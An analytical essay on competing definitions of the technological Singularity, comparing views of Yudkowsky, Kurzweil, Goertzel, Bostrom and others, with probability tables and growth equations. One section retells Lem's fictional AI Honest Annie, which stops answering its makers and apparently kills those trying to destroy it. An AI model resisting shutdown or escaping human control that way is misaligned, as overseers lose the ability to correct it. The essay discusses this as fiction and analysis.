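Westrup's view is the closest of the four outcome views to the threshold definition, because in both cases an observer would be examining a mind. The two still differ on some machines. Yudkowsky would count a machine slightly cleverer than any human as a Singularity even if it couldn't improve itself, but Westrup would not. If a machine was less intelligent than a human but able to improve itself until it became a Power, Westrup would count it immediately, while Yudkowsky would wait until it overtook people.

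Westrup's definition has the advantage of naming the mechanism that is supposed to make the event so important. Engineers could also test for it early, by letting the system revise itself without help and measuring whether each revision made it better at making the next. If the gains kept shrinking by half, as in Yudkowsky's example of a process that stalls, there would be no bootstrapping. But good early results do not guarantee a Power at the end. Butler wondered whether intelligence might have some unknown limit, comparable to the speed of light, that would make the curve level off. If it does, an engineer who announced the Singularity after ten successful rounds might have to withdraw the announcement.

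Westrup went further and wrote that any truly self-sustaining feedback loop acting on human knowledge or intelligence would lead to a singularity. This is too broad, since science has been such a loop for centuries. Existing knowledge helps people find more, and better instruments help them build better instruments. Kurzweil traces the same pattern back through the history of technology and into biological evolution. Such feedback can produce exponential growth, hyperbolic growth or shrinking gains that add up to very little, so the existence of a loop is not enough to show that a singularity will follow.

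### One forecast, two dates

Kurzweil's forecasts show how much can depend on the definition. He told More in February 2002 that a machine would pass the Turing test in 2029, meaning that people could not tell its conversation from a human's. But he wrote that this milestone "does not represent the Singularity", because it would not immediately change human identity so profoundly as to tear the fabric of history. He expected the Singularity around 2045.

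He gave much the same dates in the chat with Vinge that June. He expected "strong AI" by 2029 and said it would soar past human intelligence because machines can copy knowledge to one another and their hardware keeps improving. "But that's not the Singularity", he added. In his view, technology would appear to tear the fabric of human understanding only in the mid-2040s, when strong AI had combined with nanotechnology and other trends. Under the threshold definition, the same forecast puts the Singularity in 2029 or soon afterwards, about sixteen years earlier.

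Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, asked how Kurzweil reconciled the two dates. Kurzweil answered that passing the Turing test would not change history at once. Many more such machines would have to exist, they would have to develop into true superintelligences, and everything would need time to mature. Dozois suggested that perhaps the AIs would have the Singularity and the rest of us would not.

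The answer did not satisfy Yudkowsky, who a few days later, in "How Kurzweil lost the Singularity", called the gap between the dates "bizarre". He recalled asking Kurzweil at another meeting why AIs that think a million times faster than people would not speed up the development of technology. Kurzweil had replied that this was another reason to expect Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to stay on course. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil's Singularity was really "the ordinary progress of technology". He wrote that in Kurzweil's world, industry would produce superhuman minds along with its other luxuries and then continue at exactly the same pace.

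Kurzweil's published numbers lend this complaint some support. His 2001 essay has a formula for the computing power that $1,000 buys, which he fitted to twentieth-century machines and extended through the twenty-first. Under this formula, that power grows by a factor of about 2.2 in 2028 and about 2.3 in 2030, so the arrival in 2029 of machines that far surpass their designers causes no visible jump. He also estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade. If that continued, progress in 2045 would be about 23 times as fast as in 2000, and a century's worth at the old rate would take a little over four years. People would find that extraordinary, but the curve would still be smooth.

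In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil considers the objection that progress cannot keep accelerating because humans will be unable to keep up. He answers that machines will take over the thinking, which "will enable the trend to continue". On this view, superhuman minds matter a great deal, because without them progress would stop accelerating. This makes his remark about Moore's law seem less strange, since it may take more and more thought to maintain even a steady rate of doubling.

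He also did not always treat such minds as business as usual. The 2001 essay imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster, for whom a year would be like a millennium. This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's charge, but also with a rate of progress that doubles every decade. At that pace, progress would not be a thousand times as fast as in 2000 until about 2100.

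Yudkowsky and Kurzweil disagreed about whether faster researchers add another factor of x to the equation. Yudkowsky thought they would, while Kurzweil thought they mostly replace human effort that would otherwise run short. Kurzweil also had a reason to avoid defining the Singularity by the first superhuman mind. When Yudkowsky asked in the chat what he would say to the first team to create an enhanced human or a self-improving AI, Kurzweil replied that he did not think "the threshold is that clear cut". He said that enhanced humans already existed, as did programs that could improve themselves within narrow limits.

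Kurzweil's formula implied that a dollar would buy about 220,000 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, but growth has so far been slower. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he puts the actual gain since 2005 at about 11,200 times, after inflation. The two measures may not match exactly, but a gain of 11,200 times corresponds to a doubling about every sixteen months. In 2005 he had put the doubling time at about a year and expected it to shrink.

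Kurzweil nevertheless writes in the 2024 book that the Singularity is on schedule for around 2045, although Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* reports that he now says only that it will happen some time in the 2040s. He calls the word a metaphor for people's present inability to comprehend such a radical shift, and repeats that exponential growth does not imply infinity.

Kurzweil's emphasis has moved from the pace of change to a merger of people with machines. He had already described human and machine intelligence combining into something bigger than itself in *The Singularity* (Kurzweil, March 2001). In the 2024 version, nanotechnology connects people's brains to layers of artificial neurons in the cloud. Daniel S. Smith, a Times of Israel blogger, quotes Kurzweil as saying that expanding human intelligence "millions-fold" in this way is "the core of my definition".

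This version has a clearer test than a rupture in history, since doctors could count the people with such connections and psychologists could measure what they had gained. It also moves Kurzweil's definition further from Yudkowsky's. According to JD Supra's *Ray Kurzweil's New Book*, the human-level AI that Kurzweil expects in 2029 must match the top experts in every specialised field. No human can do that, so the machine would arguably be a greater-than-human intelligence once it met that standard. If such machines arrived and people refused to connect their brains to them, the Singularity would have happened by Yudkowsky's definition but not by Kurzweil's.

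## May a definition rest on claims that could be false?

No study of Kurzweil's expert machines could settle whether he or Yudkowsky had defined the Singularity correctly. Goertzel thought he could rule out Yudkowsky's definition before such machines existed, because it depended on claims that might be false. He began his message of 30 July 2001 by answering "Not mine" to the question Westrup had asked Yudkowsky the day before, "By who's definition?"

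### Goertzel's argument

Goertzel had no quarrel with Yudkowsky's forecast. He agreed that the creation of a transhuman intelligence, his term for a greater-than-human one, was the likeliest path to a Singularity and very likely to produce one. He objected only to making this the definition. Set out in steps, his argument is:

1. A greater-than-human intelligence could conceivably arise without far-reaching effects on humanity as a whole, like the AI in a Stanislaw Lem story that stops talking to people once it becomes superintelligent.
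2. People could conceivably remake the solar system with nanotechnology and yet discover that nobody can build a mind significantly more intelligent than a human.
3. So it is not certain that a greater-than-human intelligence would lead to a Singularity, or that a Singularity would need one.
4. If something is part of a word's definition, it is certain.
5. So the arrival of a greater-than-human intelligence is not the definition of the Singularity.

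Goertzel does not state the fourth step, but he relies on it when he writes that these claims "can't reasonably be posited with 100% certainty" and concludes that they are not the definition.

Yudkowsky's definition requires the first greater-than-human intelligence to be both sufficient and necessary for a Singularity, so that neither ever occurs without the other. Lem's AI is meant to show that such an intelligence can occur without a Singularity, and so is not sufficient. The nanotechnology example is meant to show that a Singularity can occur without such an intelligence, which is therefore not necessary. Either example would be enough to refute the definition.

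The world in the nanotechnology example has no *significantly* greater intelligence, but it might still contain a slightly greater one, and Yudkowsky's wording covered both ("big or small"). Goertzel fixes this at the end of his paragraph by describing a world with no superhuman intelligence at all.

Westrup replied that he tended to agree with both counterexamples, but added that many nanotechnology projects would need extremely sophisticated control software, so strong AI might have to come first. If he is right, the second example is less likely than it looks. Goertzel had already called it "immensely unlikely", though, and Goertzel's argument holds as long as it is possible.

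The argument is weakest where it moves from the examples to the third step, because that move requires deciding whether each example contains a Singularity. Goertzel assumes that Lem's AI is not one, and he calls the feats of nanotechnology "Singularity-ish". Anyone who used the word for the first greater-than-human intelligence would give the opposite answer in both cases. They would also find it strange to call such an intelligence "very likely" to lead to a Singularity, since by their usage it would be one. Goertzel therefore assumes that the Singularity is an outcome. Whether he was entitled to assume this depends on what kind of definition he was attacking.

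### Reports and decisions

A *descriptive definition* states what a word already means to the people who use it. It can be false, and the usual way to refute it is to describe a case and ask whether those people would apply the word. If someone defines a bachelor as a man who lives alone, a married lighthouse keeper who lives alone shows the mistake. Goertzel's examples work the same way. If most people on the list would have said that the Singularity had not happened in the case of Lem's silent AI, then "Singularity" did not mean the first greater-than-human intelligence to them.

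Used this way, the argument does not really depend on certainty. The angles of a flat triangle certainly add up to 180 degrees, but nobody defines a triangle by that fact. Nobody in 1700 could have been certain that water was made of hydrogen and oxygen, yet chemists now define it that way. Goertzel had no actual Singularity to examine, so he could only ask what people would say about imaginary ones.

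A *stipulative definition* is a decision to use a word in a certain way. It can be useful or useless but not false, because it is not a claim about the world or about how other people use the word. Several writers on the Singularity openly stipulated their definitions. Vinge introduced the term in 1993 "for the purposes of this paper". Butler called his version "the working definition I use". In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil noted that the word had "divergent definitions". For his purposes there, he took it to mean a time when nonbiological intelligence dominates the purely biological kind.

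Goertzel's argument fails against a definition of this kind. If Yudkowsky simply decided to call the first greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity, then Lem's AI is an uneventful Singularity, and the nanotechnological transformation is a spectacular event that needs another name. Both results may be awkward, but neither is a contradiction.

Yudkowsky's wording doesn't make clear which kind of definition he was giving. He wrote that the Singularity "is defined to occur" at a certain point, without saying who defined it that way. But Corbin had just described what the Singularity Institute meant by the word, and Yudkowsky was correcting him as the institute's research fellow. This context suggests that he was reporting the institute's own decision, which he was in a good position to know.

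But two hours after Goertzel's message, Yudkowsky reposted his letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, which made a descriptive claim, one that could be false, about how everyone uses the word. He had written to correct a contributor named Swaine, who defined the Singularity by the rush of change and a "massive failure in the art of predicting the future". Yudkowsky replied that this was "not the historical meaning" and told readers what the word "really means".

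Yudkowsky also conceded in the letter that people often used the word in Swaine's way. If so, the threshold definition described at best only part of how people used it in 2000, and his case had to rest on the word's history. Settling that history requires reading what Vinge and others wrote, because thought experiments about silent AIs can't settle it.

Stipulation would have protected Yudkowsky's definition from Goertzel's objection, but a purely stipulated definition contains no information about the world. Suppose engineers build a mind slightly cleverer than any human and keep it disconnected from everything. This would be the Singularity by definition, but claiming that the world is therefore about to change beyond recognition would require evidence about this particular mind.

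Yudkowsky himself later explained this mistake well in *Arguing "By Definition"* (2008). He wrote that people insist that one thing is "by definition" another when they want to bring in an association that the definition does not contain. One of his examples is the claim that atheism is by definition a religion. In another, most hobbits have ten fingers, but that is no reason to expect ten on Tolkien's Frodo after you have counted nine. In the same way, an observer who knows that the new mind is disconnected should forecast from that fact, whatever the mind is called.

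Yudkowsky called the phrase "by definition", when used outside mathematics, one of the most alarming signs of a flawed argument he had found. He had been informally tracking it for thirteen years, which would include the summer of 2001. He did not make this mistake in his message to Corbin, because he drew no conclusion about the world from his definition.

### Definitions that name a cause

Goertzel's test is also awkward for some outcome definitions. Newstrom's, Butler's and Corbin's definitions pass it because none of them says what must cause the Singularity, but this also makes them too broad. Corbin's, for example, includes an asteroid impact. Requiring a particular cause would narrow them, but then someone can imagine the same upheaval with a different cause, as Goertzel did.

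Even Goertzel's term "technological Singularity" assumes something that could be false, that technology will be the first thing to produce the runaway change. Newstrom had suggested that the advent of a true religion might produce the same change, and nobody can be certain that it won't do so first.

A later definition shows how much there is to go wrong. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* requires four things:

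- an unprecedented, radical discontinuity in human history
- AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans, which trigger it
- a fairly short transition, lasting perhaps a decade at most
- outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee.

If enhanced humans caused the same discontinuity, the second condition would fail. If AIs caused it over thirty years, the third would.

Defining something by its cause need not be a fault. Sunburn is a burn caused by the sun, so an identical burn from a lamp is not sunburn. A doctor who defines it this way isn't claiming that all burns come from the sun, or that anyone will get burnt this summer. In the same way, "a transformation caused by greater-than-human intelligence" is a condition that events may or may not meet, while "greater-than-human intelligence will cause a transformation" is a claim that may be false. Goertzel was right that a definition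 cannot make such a claim true, but that doesn't rule out mentioning the cause in a definition.

A definition may include conditions that might never be met, provided that nobody treats the definition as a reason to think they will be. Each added condition gives the definition's author more to prove. Hanson made this point on the Extropians list in July 1998. He was replying to a man who held that "gods", meaning posthumans, were by definition incomprehensible to us. The man wrote that if he could predict what a posthuman would do, it would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson replied that there is a vast region between a wind-up toy and the incomprehensible, and asked, "Given your definition, why should we believe there will ever be gods?"

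Adding a condition to a definition can also hide a question that people need to ask. In the message that Newstrom answered, Spike Jones wrote that he could not see why runaway improvement would automatically follow from a super-capable machine, since he had no idea what would motivate it. Under the threshold definition, he was asking what would happen after the Singularity, and the answer could be "nothing much". Under Westrup's definition, a machine that could not bootstrap itself would not be a Singularity, but knowing this would not help Jones work out what his machine would do.

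In his September 1998 reply to the discussion that Hanson had organised, Vinge reduced his position to two fairly separate claims. He said that superhuman intelligence seemed a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Either claim could be false. Vinge ranked "no Singularity" as the second most likely future, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of software.

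The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* examines the claim that AI systems able to improve themselves will soon be many times more intelligent than a typical person. Thorstad argues that this claim rests on assumptions about growth that lack adequate support. Because he calls it a hypothesis, he can argue that there is too little reason to believe it without first arguing about what the word "singularity" means.

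### Bostrom's three claims

Nick Bostrom had already noticed the problem in 1998, in his contribution to Hanson's discussion. More and Vita-More (2013) reprinted it in *The Transhumanist Reader*. Bostrom distinguished three things that people called the singularity:

- **Verticality:** a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
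- **Unpredictability:** a point in time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe that superhuman AI would arrive, that progress would become extremely fast, and that people would be unable to predict what followed. Bostrom could not tell whether all three claims were part of the definition of the singularity. If the first two came true but people could still predict a good deal, one could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this choice "a purely verbal question", but one worth settling so that people did not talk past each other.

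The three claims can each be true or false, so there are eight combinations. For each combination, the table shows whether a Singularity has occurred under four definitions. The threshold definition requires only Superintelligence, the pace definition only Verticality, and the prediction definition only Unpredictability. The fourth definition requires all three claims. The table assumes that any greater-than-human mind is an AI, because Bostrom's Superintelligence covers only artificial minds, whereas Yudkowsky would also count an enhanced human.

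| Superintelligence | Verticality | Unpredictability | Example | Threshold | Pace | Prediction | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | AIs remake the world too fast for anyone to follow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True | True | False | AIs speed up progress enormously, along lines people foresaw | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| True | False | True | AIs change the world slowly, in ways nobody could foresee | Yes | No | Yes | No |
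| True | False | False | Lem's AI leaves people to carry on as before | Yes | No | No | No |
| False | True | True | Nanotechnology brings very fast change that nobody could foresee | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| False | True | False | Nanotechnology brings very fast change that people foresaw | No | Yes | No | No |
| False | False | True | A slow upheaval makes every forecast worthless | No | No | Yes | No |
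| False | False | False | Progress continues much as before | No | No | No | No |

The four definitions agree only in the first and last rows. The threshold and pace definitions give different answers in four of the eight rows. The second row is Bostrom's puzzle, where the answer is yes under the threshold and pace definitions and no under the other two.

The rows are not equally likely. Someone who thinks superhuman AI would almost certainly bring the other two changes, and that nothing else could, will put nearly all the probability on the first and last rows. That person may not notice for years that the word has several meanings.

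Vinge answered part of Bostrom's question. In a passage Hanson quoted to the list, he called Verticality "just a plausible side effect of the creation of superintelligence", which suggests that he would have counted the third row as a Singularity. Broderick also quotes him as saying, "I don't necessarily see any vertical asymptotes." Vinge's position on Unpredictability is less clear. He claimed that progress would become less understandable, which is much weaker than claiming that people could predict nothing, so his claim could be true even in the second row. But he did not say whether there would still be a Singularity if this weaker claim were false too.

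Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made Unpredictability part of the definition, because doing so created "a mental block". If nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody can tell which present actions would make it go well, so there is no point in trying. Bostrom himself predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought its values would probably be those of its creators unless they made a serious mistake, so one might predict a great deal by working out who the creators would be and what they would want.

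Bostrom considered the question purely verbal, but he had fairly definite views about how to use the word. He thought nanotechnology without superintelligence would bring very fast progress by present standards but not a singularity, because the design problems were so large that it would take several years before most things were made with nanotechnology. With superintelligence but no nanotechnology, he thought there "might still be a singularity", because important features of the world could change radically in a very short time. In both cases he looked at how quickly the world would change. His disagreement with Goertzel about nanotechnology was therefore mainly about engineering, since he expected it to work more slowly than Goertzel did.

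### What happens to a forecast

The choice of definition can make a large difference to the probability that someone gives for the Singularity. Take a forecaster, with invented figures, who thinks there is an 80% chance that a greater-than-human intelligence will ever exist. If it does, she gives a 50% chance that the world will be transformed. If it doesn't, she thinks something else might still transform the world, but gives this only a 10% chance. Her beliefs fill four boxes:

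| | World transformed | World not transformed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than-human intelligence | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| No such intelligence | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

If a journalist asks her how likely the Singularity is, she should say 80% under the threshold definition, 42% under an outcome definition that allows any cause, and 40% under a definition that requires both the intelligence and the transformation. Her beliefs are the same in each case, but a headline writer could present the first answer as confidence and the last as doubt.

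The same news also changes her probability by different amounts under the two definitions. Suppose she learns only that the first greater-than-human intelligence has arrived. Her probability rises from 80% to 100% under the threshold definition, but only from 42% to 50% under the outcome definition. If she learns instead that such an intelligence is impossible, her probability falls to zero under the threshold definition and to 10% under the outcome definition.

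The boxes also separate the two claims Goertzel granted to Yudkowsky. The first is that greater-than-human intelligence is the most likely path to a Singularity. In this example, it is present in 0.40 of the 0.42 probability that the world is transformed, or about 95%. The second is that such an intelligence is very likely to lead to a Singularity, but here the probability is only 50%. So someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. Lem's AI shows that greater-than-human intelligence might not lead to a Singularity, and the nanotechnology story shows that a Singularity might happen without it.

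Goertzel accepted both. If the chance of transformation given a greater-than-human intelligence is 95%, and the other figures are unchanged, the probability of a Singularity is 0.76 + 0.02 = 78% under the outcome definition and 80% under the threshold definition. The choice of definition hardly affects the forecast for someone with beliefs like his, but it matters much more for people who, like the forecaster, think a superhuman mind might well change little.

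Adding conditions to a definition also makes it less likely that all of them will be met. Suppose that each of Transpolitica's four conditions has an 80% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are. The chance of all four is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%, which may surprise readers who find each condition plausible on its own.

### Doing without the word

David Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it. His main example, from William James, is a dispute about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The man walks round a tree while the squirrel, on the trunk, keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. He goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being to the north of it, then the east, the south and the west, but not if it means being in front of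 it, then on one side, behind it and on the other side. The dispute ends once people distinguish the two meanings.

According to Chalmers, a dispute can still be verbal when one party is wrong about what the word means. Suppose both parties mean by "go round" whatever their community means by it, and the community has just one meaning. Then one of them is mistaken about language. The same applies to Yudkowsky's claim about what "Singularity" really means. Evidence from Vinge's writings could show whether Yudkowsky was right, but it would not make any future event more or less likely.

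Chalmers offers a test, the *method of elimination*. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence that they still disagree about and whose truth bears on the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word. If they can't, it was probably verbal, unless the word is so basic that nobody can state the disagreement without it, as might happen if a language had only one moral term. "Singularity" is not that basic, since everyone on the list explained it in other words.

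Yudkowsky described a similar technique, quoted in the wiki article *Rationalist taboo*, of seeing whether you can manage without a troublesome term before trying to define it. In his *Disputing Definitions* (2008), two men, Albert and Barry, argue over whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. They agree about virtually everything happening in the forest, but they don't feel that they agree. By the end, one asks who gave the other the right to decide what counts as common usage. Westrup had asked Yudkowsky a similar question seven years earlier.

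Without the word "Singularity", Goertzel and Yudkowsky would have had little to disagree about. Both thought that greater-than-human intelligence was likely to come and very likely to transform the world. Yudkowsky had admitted in 1998 that an AI might stall a little above the human level, so he too allowed that a greater-than-human mind might change little. He had also worried about a war fought with nanotechnology, which could transform the world without any such mind. They might have differed over how likely these cases were, since Goertzel gave no figures, but they didn't disagree about that in either message. By Chalmers's test, their dispute was close to purely verbal.

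The result is different for Yudkowsky's later dispute with Kurzweil. For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing X with two new terms, one for each answer. The philosopher Mark Balaguer recommends much the same in *Free will as an open scientific problem*. He writes that if you want to know what the solar system is like, you can forget the word "planet" and introduce new terms with clearly defined meanings.

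We can call the first greater-than-human intelligence singularity₁ and a rupture in human history singularity₂. Kurzweil expected singularity₁ in 2029 or soon after and singularity₂ in the mid-2040s. Part of the dispute disappears, because we no longer have to decide which of his dates is the date of the Singularity. But he and Yudkowsky would still disagree about how soon singularity₂ would follow singularity₁, which is a factual question that new definitions cannot settle.

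The subscripts would also have made Yudkowsky's own writing clearer. In his June 2002 reply to Goertzel about Kurzweil, he used "Singularity" for the events that grow out of transhuman intelligence. In the next paragraph he wrote that "the production of transhuman intelligence" was "known to us as the 'Singularity'". The first use is singularity₂, or something like it, and the second is singularity₁.

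Cohnitz (2020) writes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute would seem to be to declare it over. Chalmers is more careful, because some verbal disputes have practical consequences. People who argue over what counts as murder may be arguing about a word, but someone can go to prison depending on the answer. Promises and contracts also depend on words, and a term such as "torture" affects how people feel about whatever it describes.

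"Singularity" has had some of this practical importance. Anyone who bets on a Singularity by 2045 needs to know what would win the bet. Donors to an institute devoted to creating the Singularity might reasonably ask whether the institute's work would be done once one slightly superhuman mind existed. Yudkowsky also knew that the word attracted people. He complained that Kurzweil was using it as a "brand name", but thought this might do some good, since people who liked Kurzweil's version might search for the word online and find the Singularity Institute.

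Bostrom eventually chose the simplest solution and gave up the word "singularity". In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, he told readers that the book was not about "the miscellaneous notions sometimes gathered under the rubric of 'the singularity'". Writers who do this still have to say how likely it is that a greater-than-human intelligence would leave the world much as it was, and whether anything else could transform it as thoroughly.

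## Can superhuman intelligence and the transformation come apart?

Goertzel's two examples only had to be possible to show that the two definitions can differ. Whether the choice between them will ever matter in practice depends on how likely such cases are. That depends on what could keep a superhuman mind from transforming the world, or let people transform it without one.

### The machine that stopped talking

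The silent AI in Goertzel's first example is Honest Annie, from *Golem XIV*, a long story that Lem presents in *Imaginary Magnitude* as a scholarly book from 2047. In the story, the Pentagon builds a series of computers to plan its wars, but the most intelligent ones prefer philosophy. One of them, Golem XIV, tells a panel of experts that American supremacy does not interest it. Annie, short for "annihilator", is even more powerful and is the programme's last hope. After nine months of ordinary education, she cuts herself off from the outside world and stops answering questions.

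Goertzel left out what happens next. The news leaks, and the scandal ruins several political careers. The two machines end up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Annie generates her own power. A terrorist group tries to blow up both machines with a lorry full of dynamite, but the lorry's brakes jam. On another attempt, a radio transmitter fails. Two of the plotters get meningitis, a fire injures others, and finally the dynamite goes off during loading and kills four. The accidents happen farther and farther from the machines. The following spring, in its last lecture, Golem reveals that Annie's thoughts act on matter directly, without nerves or muscles. The narrator of the afterword believes, without proof, that she caused the accidents and gave them no more thought than a person gives to swatting flies.

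Lem's story still supports Goertzel, who asked only for a transhuman intelligence without "far-reaching effects for humanity as a whole". The story's scandal and four deaths fall well short of such effects, and the public soon forgets both machines after they go silent for good. But Annie leaves the world alone only because people do not interest her, and the narrator thinks that an attempt to destroy her might have ended in catastrophe. A superhuman mind with no way to act would also leave the world as it was. The two cases count the same under either definition, but they are very different for people who have to live with the machine, because Annie could transform the world if she became interested in it.

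The example also concerns a single machine. For the world to stay as it was, every later machine would have to be just as indifferent, or people would have to stop building them. Both happen in Lem's story. An expert testifies that the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave, and the Pentagon gives up after spending $276 billion. In 1998 Bostrom rejected the idea behind this testimony. He thought it a mistake to expect a sufficiently intelligent being to rebel and choose a worthier goal. A superintelligence could have the sole goal of turning the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build one like that. If Bostrom was right, engineers who built a machine like Annie would treat her as a faulty product and try another design.

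Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also took part in the 1998 discussion, imagined a less extreme version. He wrote that very intelligent beings may have neither the wish nor the ability to run other people's lives, and gave the example of Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. He argued that humans and bacteria can both be considered the dominant species on Earth because they mostly want different things, and that superintelligent machines might likewise settle into a niche that people do not use. Vinge found this plausible and suggested that such minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data rates could be higher. He added that, unfortunately, there might still be "second and third rate superhumans stuck in our domains".

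Vinge's joke points to the main weakness of Honest Annie as a forecast. Her example shows that the first superhuman mind need not transform the world, but it does not make it likely that the tenth or the hundredth would also leave it alone.

### Nanotechnology without a better mind

In Goertzel's other example, people have molecular assemblers, machines that build products molecule by molecule, but no significantly superhuman minds. They could still provide free food for everyone, travel between universes on "quark-powered Razor scooters", and reshape the solar system into an image of Ronald McDonald's backside.

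Bostrom had already argued that nanotechnology alone would not bring a singularity, because people would need years to design the things it could make. Vinge agreed and was even more pessimistic. He expected that without superintelligence, tools and design problems would become so complicated that progress as a whole would level off. He compared this to the "golden age" of the biologist Gunther Stent, who had forecast an end to progress.

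Both men made an engineering prediction that human designers could not keep up with what assemblers could build. Goertzel assumed that they could. If he were right and the solar system were reshaped, Bostrom would lose his reason for saying that there had been no singularity. Vinge might still say there had been none, since he wrote that superhumanity was the essence of the singularity.

It would also be hard to keep superhuman minds out of Goertzel's world. Bostrom thought that nanotechnology and superintelligence would each lead to the other fairly soon. Assemblers should make it easy to build hardware more powerful than a brain, and programmers could then try to produce intelligence on it with neural networks or simulated evolution. If they failed, they could scan the brains of outstanding people and run the copies at high speed. Such a copy would be weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense,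 because it would be a human-like mind that runs faster.

Some law of nature could conceivably rule out minds of a better kind. It is much harder to imagine a law that lets people rearrange planets but stops them from running a copied brain at twice its normal speed. So Goertzel's example is far more believable if speed alone does not make a mind greater than human. If speed is enough, he has to suppose that copying a brain is impossible too, or that nobody wants to do it.

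Westrup suggested a different difficulty, that nanotechnology might need strong AI to control it. The transformation would then depend on a machine mind, but not necessarily a superhuman one, because strong AI usually means AI at about the human level. Molecular machinery can also work without a mind controlling it, as when a fertilised egg grows into a whale, although evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at the design. This example therefore supports Bostrom and Vinge's worry about design more than Westrup's worry about control.

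Westrup accepted Goertzel's examples and was not trying to defend the threshold definition. His point was that there may be very many routes to a Singularity, which he thought "the Bill Joys" had yet to realise. Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had argued in 2000 for giving up research on the most dangerous technologies. That is harder to do if many technologies lead to a Singularity.

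### A better mind in a slow world

The two definitions are most likely to disagree about whether the Singularity has happened in a case where a greater-than-human mind arrives and starts working, but changes the world only gradually. Max More, Robin Hanson and Gregory Benford each defended some version of this scenario in 1998.

More questioned two assumptions he found in Vinge's essay. One was that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI. More agreed that engineers could soon make such an AI faster, but argued that it would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and that speed would not give it better ideas about how intelligence works. Human scientists already have human-level intelligence, he pointed out, and they had not yet raised it. He thought that enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

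The other assumption was that everything would change within weeks of the first greater-than-human intelligence. More doubted this, even if the intelligence was far beyond any human's. A superintelligence would need money and other people's cooperation, and it would mostly have to work at the pace of the organisations around it. He looked forward to becoming superintelligent, but did not think he could then change the world alone. Much would depend on how many such minds there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. Even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, he expected its effects to be continuous.

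More concluded that there would be a surge and not a Singularity, which follows only if we define the Singularity by its outcome. Under the threshold definition, he was describing a Singularity and explaining why it would be less dramatic than people thought.

Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, made a similar point with a mathematical image. He wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", meaning a part of the equation that represents friction. If the equation for hyperbolic growth gains such a term,

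dx/dt = kx² − rx³,

growth no longer becomes infinite. It slows down and levels off at x = k/r. But not every kind of friction is enough. With

dx/dt = kx² − rx,

any x that starts above r/k still becomes infinite at a finite date. In Yudkowsky's half-serious speculation, infinity arrives after four years. Friction of this weaker kind, strong enough to halve the growth rate at the start, would only postpone it to about five and a half. To prevent the singularity, friction has to keep up with whatever drives the growth.

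Benford expected friction from technical problems, such as glitches and power failures, and from other people. He wrote that envy is eternal, and that anyone who took off beyond view would still have to protect themselves from "outraged humanity". Most people would not take part and would barely be aware of those who did. Those who did would have to deal with everyone else in order to command physical power.

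Vinge answered that his version of the Singularity did not require anything to become infinite, so the mathematical objection did not apply. He disagreed that superhuman beings would depend on other people, because he thought it plausible that they would soon have their own infrastructure and would not particularly need those who stayed behind. This is also the best answer to More, who argues that having to work through human organisations would slow a superintelligence down. The length of the slow period would then depend on how soon the new minds could run their own laboratories, factories and power stations.

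Vinge expected a very fast change, because computers can run simulations faster than brains can, but he admitted that a slow one would be "ever so much safer, and I hope for one". He did not treat speed as part of the definition. His list of possible futures included a "hard takeoff" and a "soft takeoff", both separate from the case in which the Singularity doesn't happen, so a soft takeoff was presumably still a Singularity. Hanson then gave up on getting a focused debate about Vinge's concept, ten days into the discussion on the list. He complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's views about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept.

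### Does each improvement get harder?

Hanson's own argument was about economic growth. If everyone's calculations suddenly took half as long, because people had become smarter or their computers faster, some kinds of production would become cheaper and world output would jump, but only once. Suppose an economy that grows at 3% a year gets a one-off gain of 20%. It grows by nearly 24% that year and then returns to 3%, so people stay richer but progress is no faster than before.

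For growth itself to speed up, each gain has to help produce the next. Hanson pictured an engineer that redesigns itself to be 1% smarter, then repeats the job. Suppose, to put figures on it, that the first improvement takes a year and that being 1% smarter makes the engineer 1% faster. If the job never gets harder, the second improvement takes 1/1.01 of a year, the third takes 1/1.01², and the total is

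1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 years.

The engineer therefore makes infinitely many improvements in 101 years. But if each improvement is 1% harder than the one before, the added difficulty cancels the added speed, and every improvement takes a year. If each is 2% harder, each takes longer than the last.

Hanson thought improving intelligence would get harder, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen steadily over the century without accelerating. Engineers had worked with ever better computers for decades, but Moore's law had not sped up because, he wrote, "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder".

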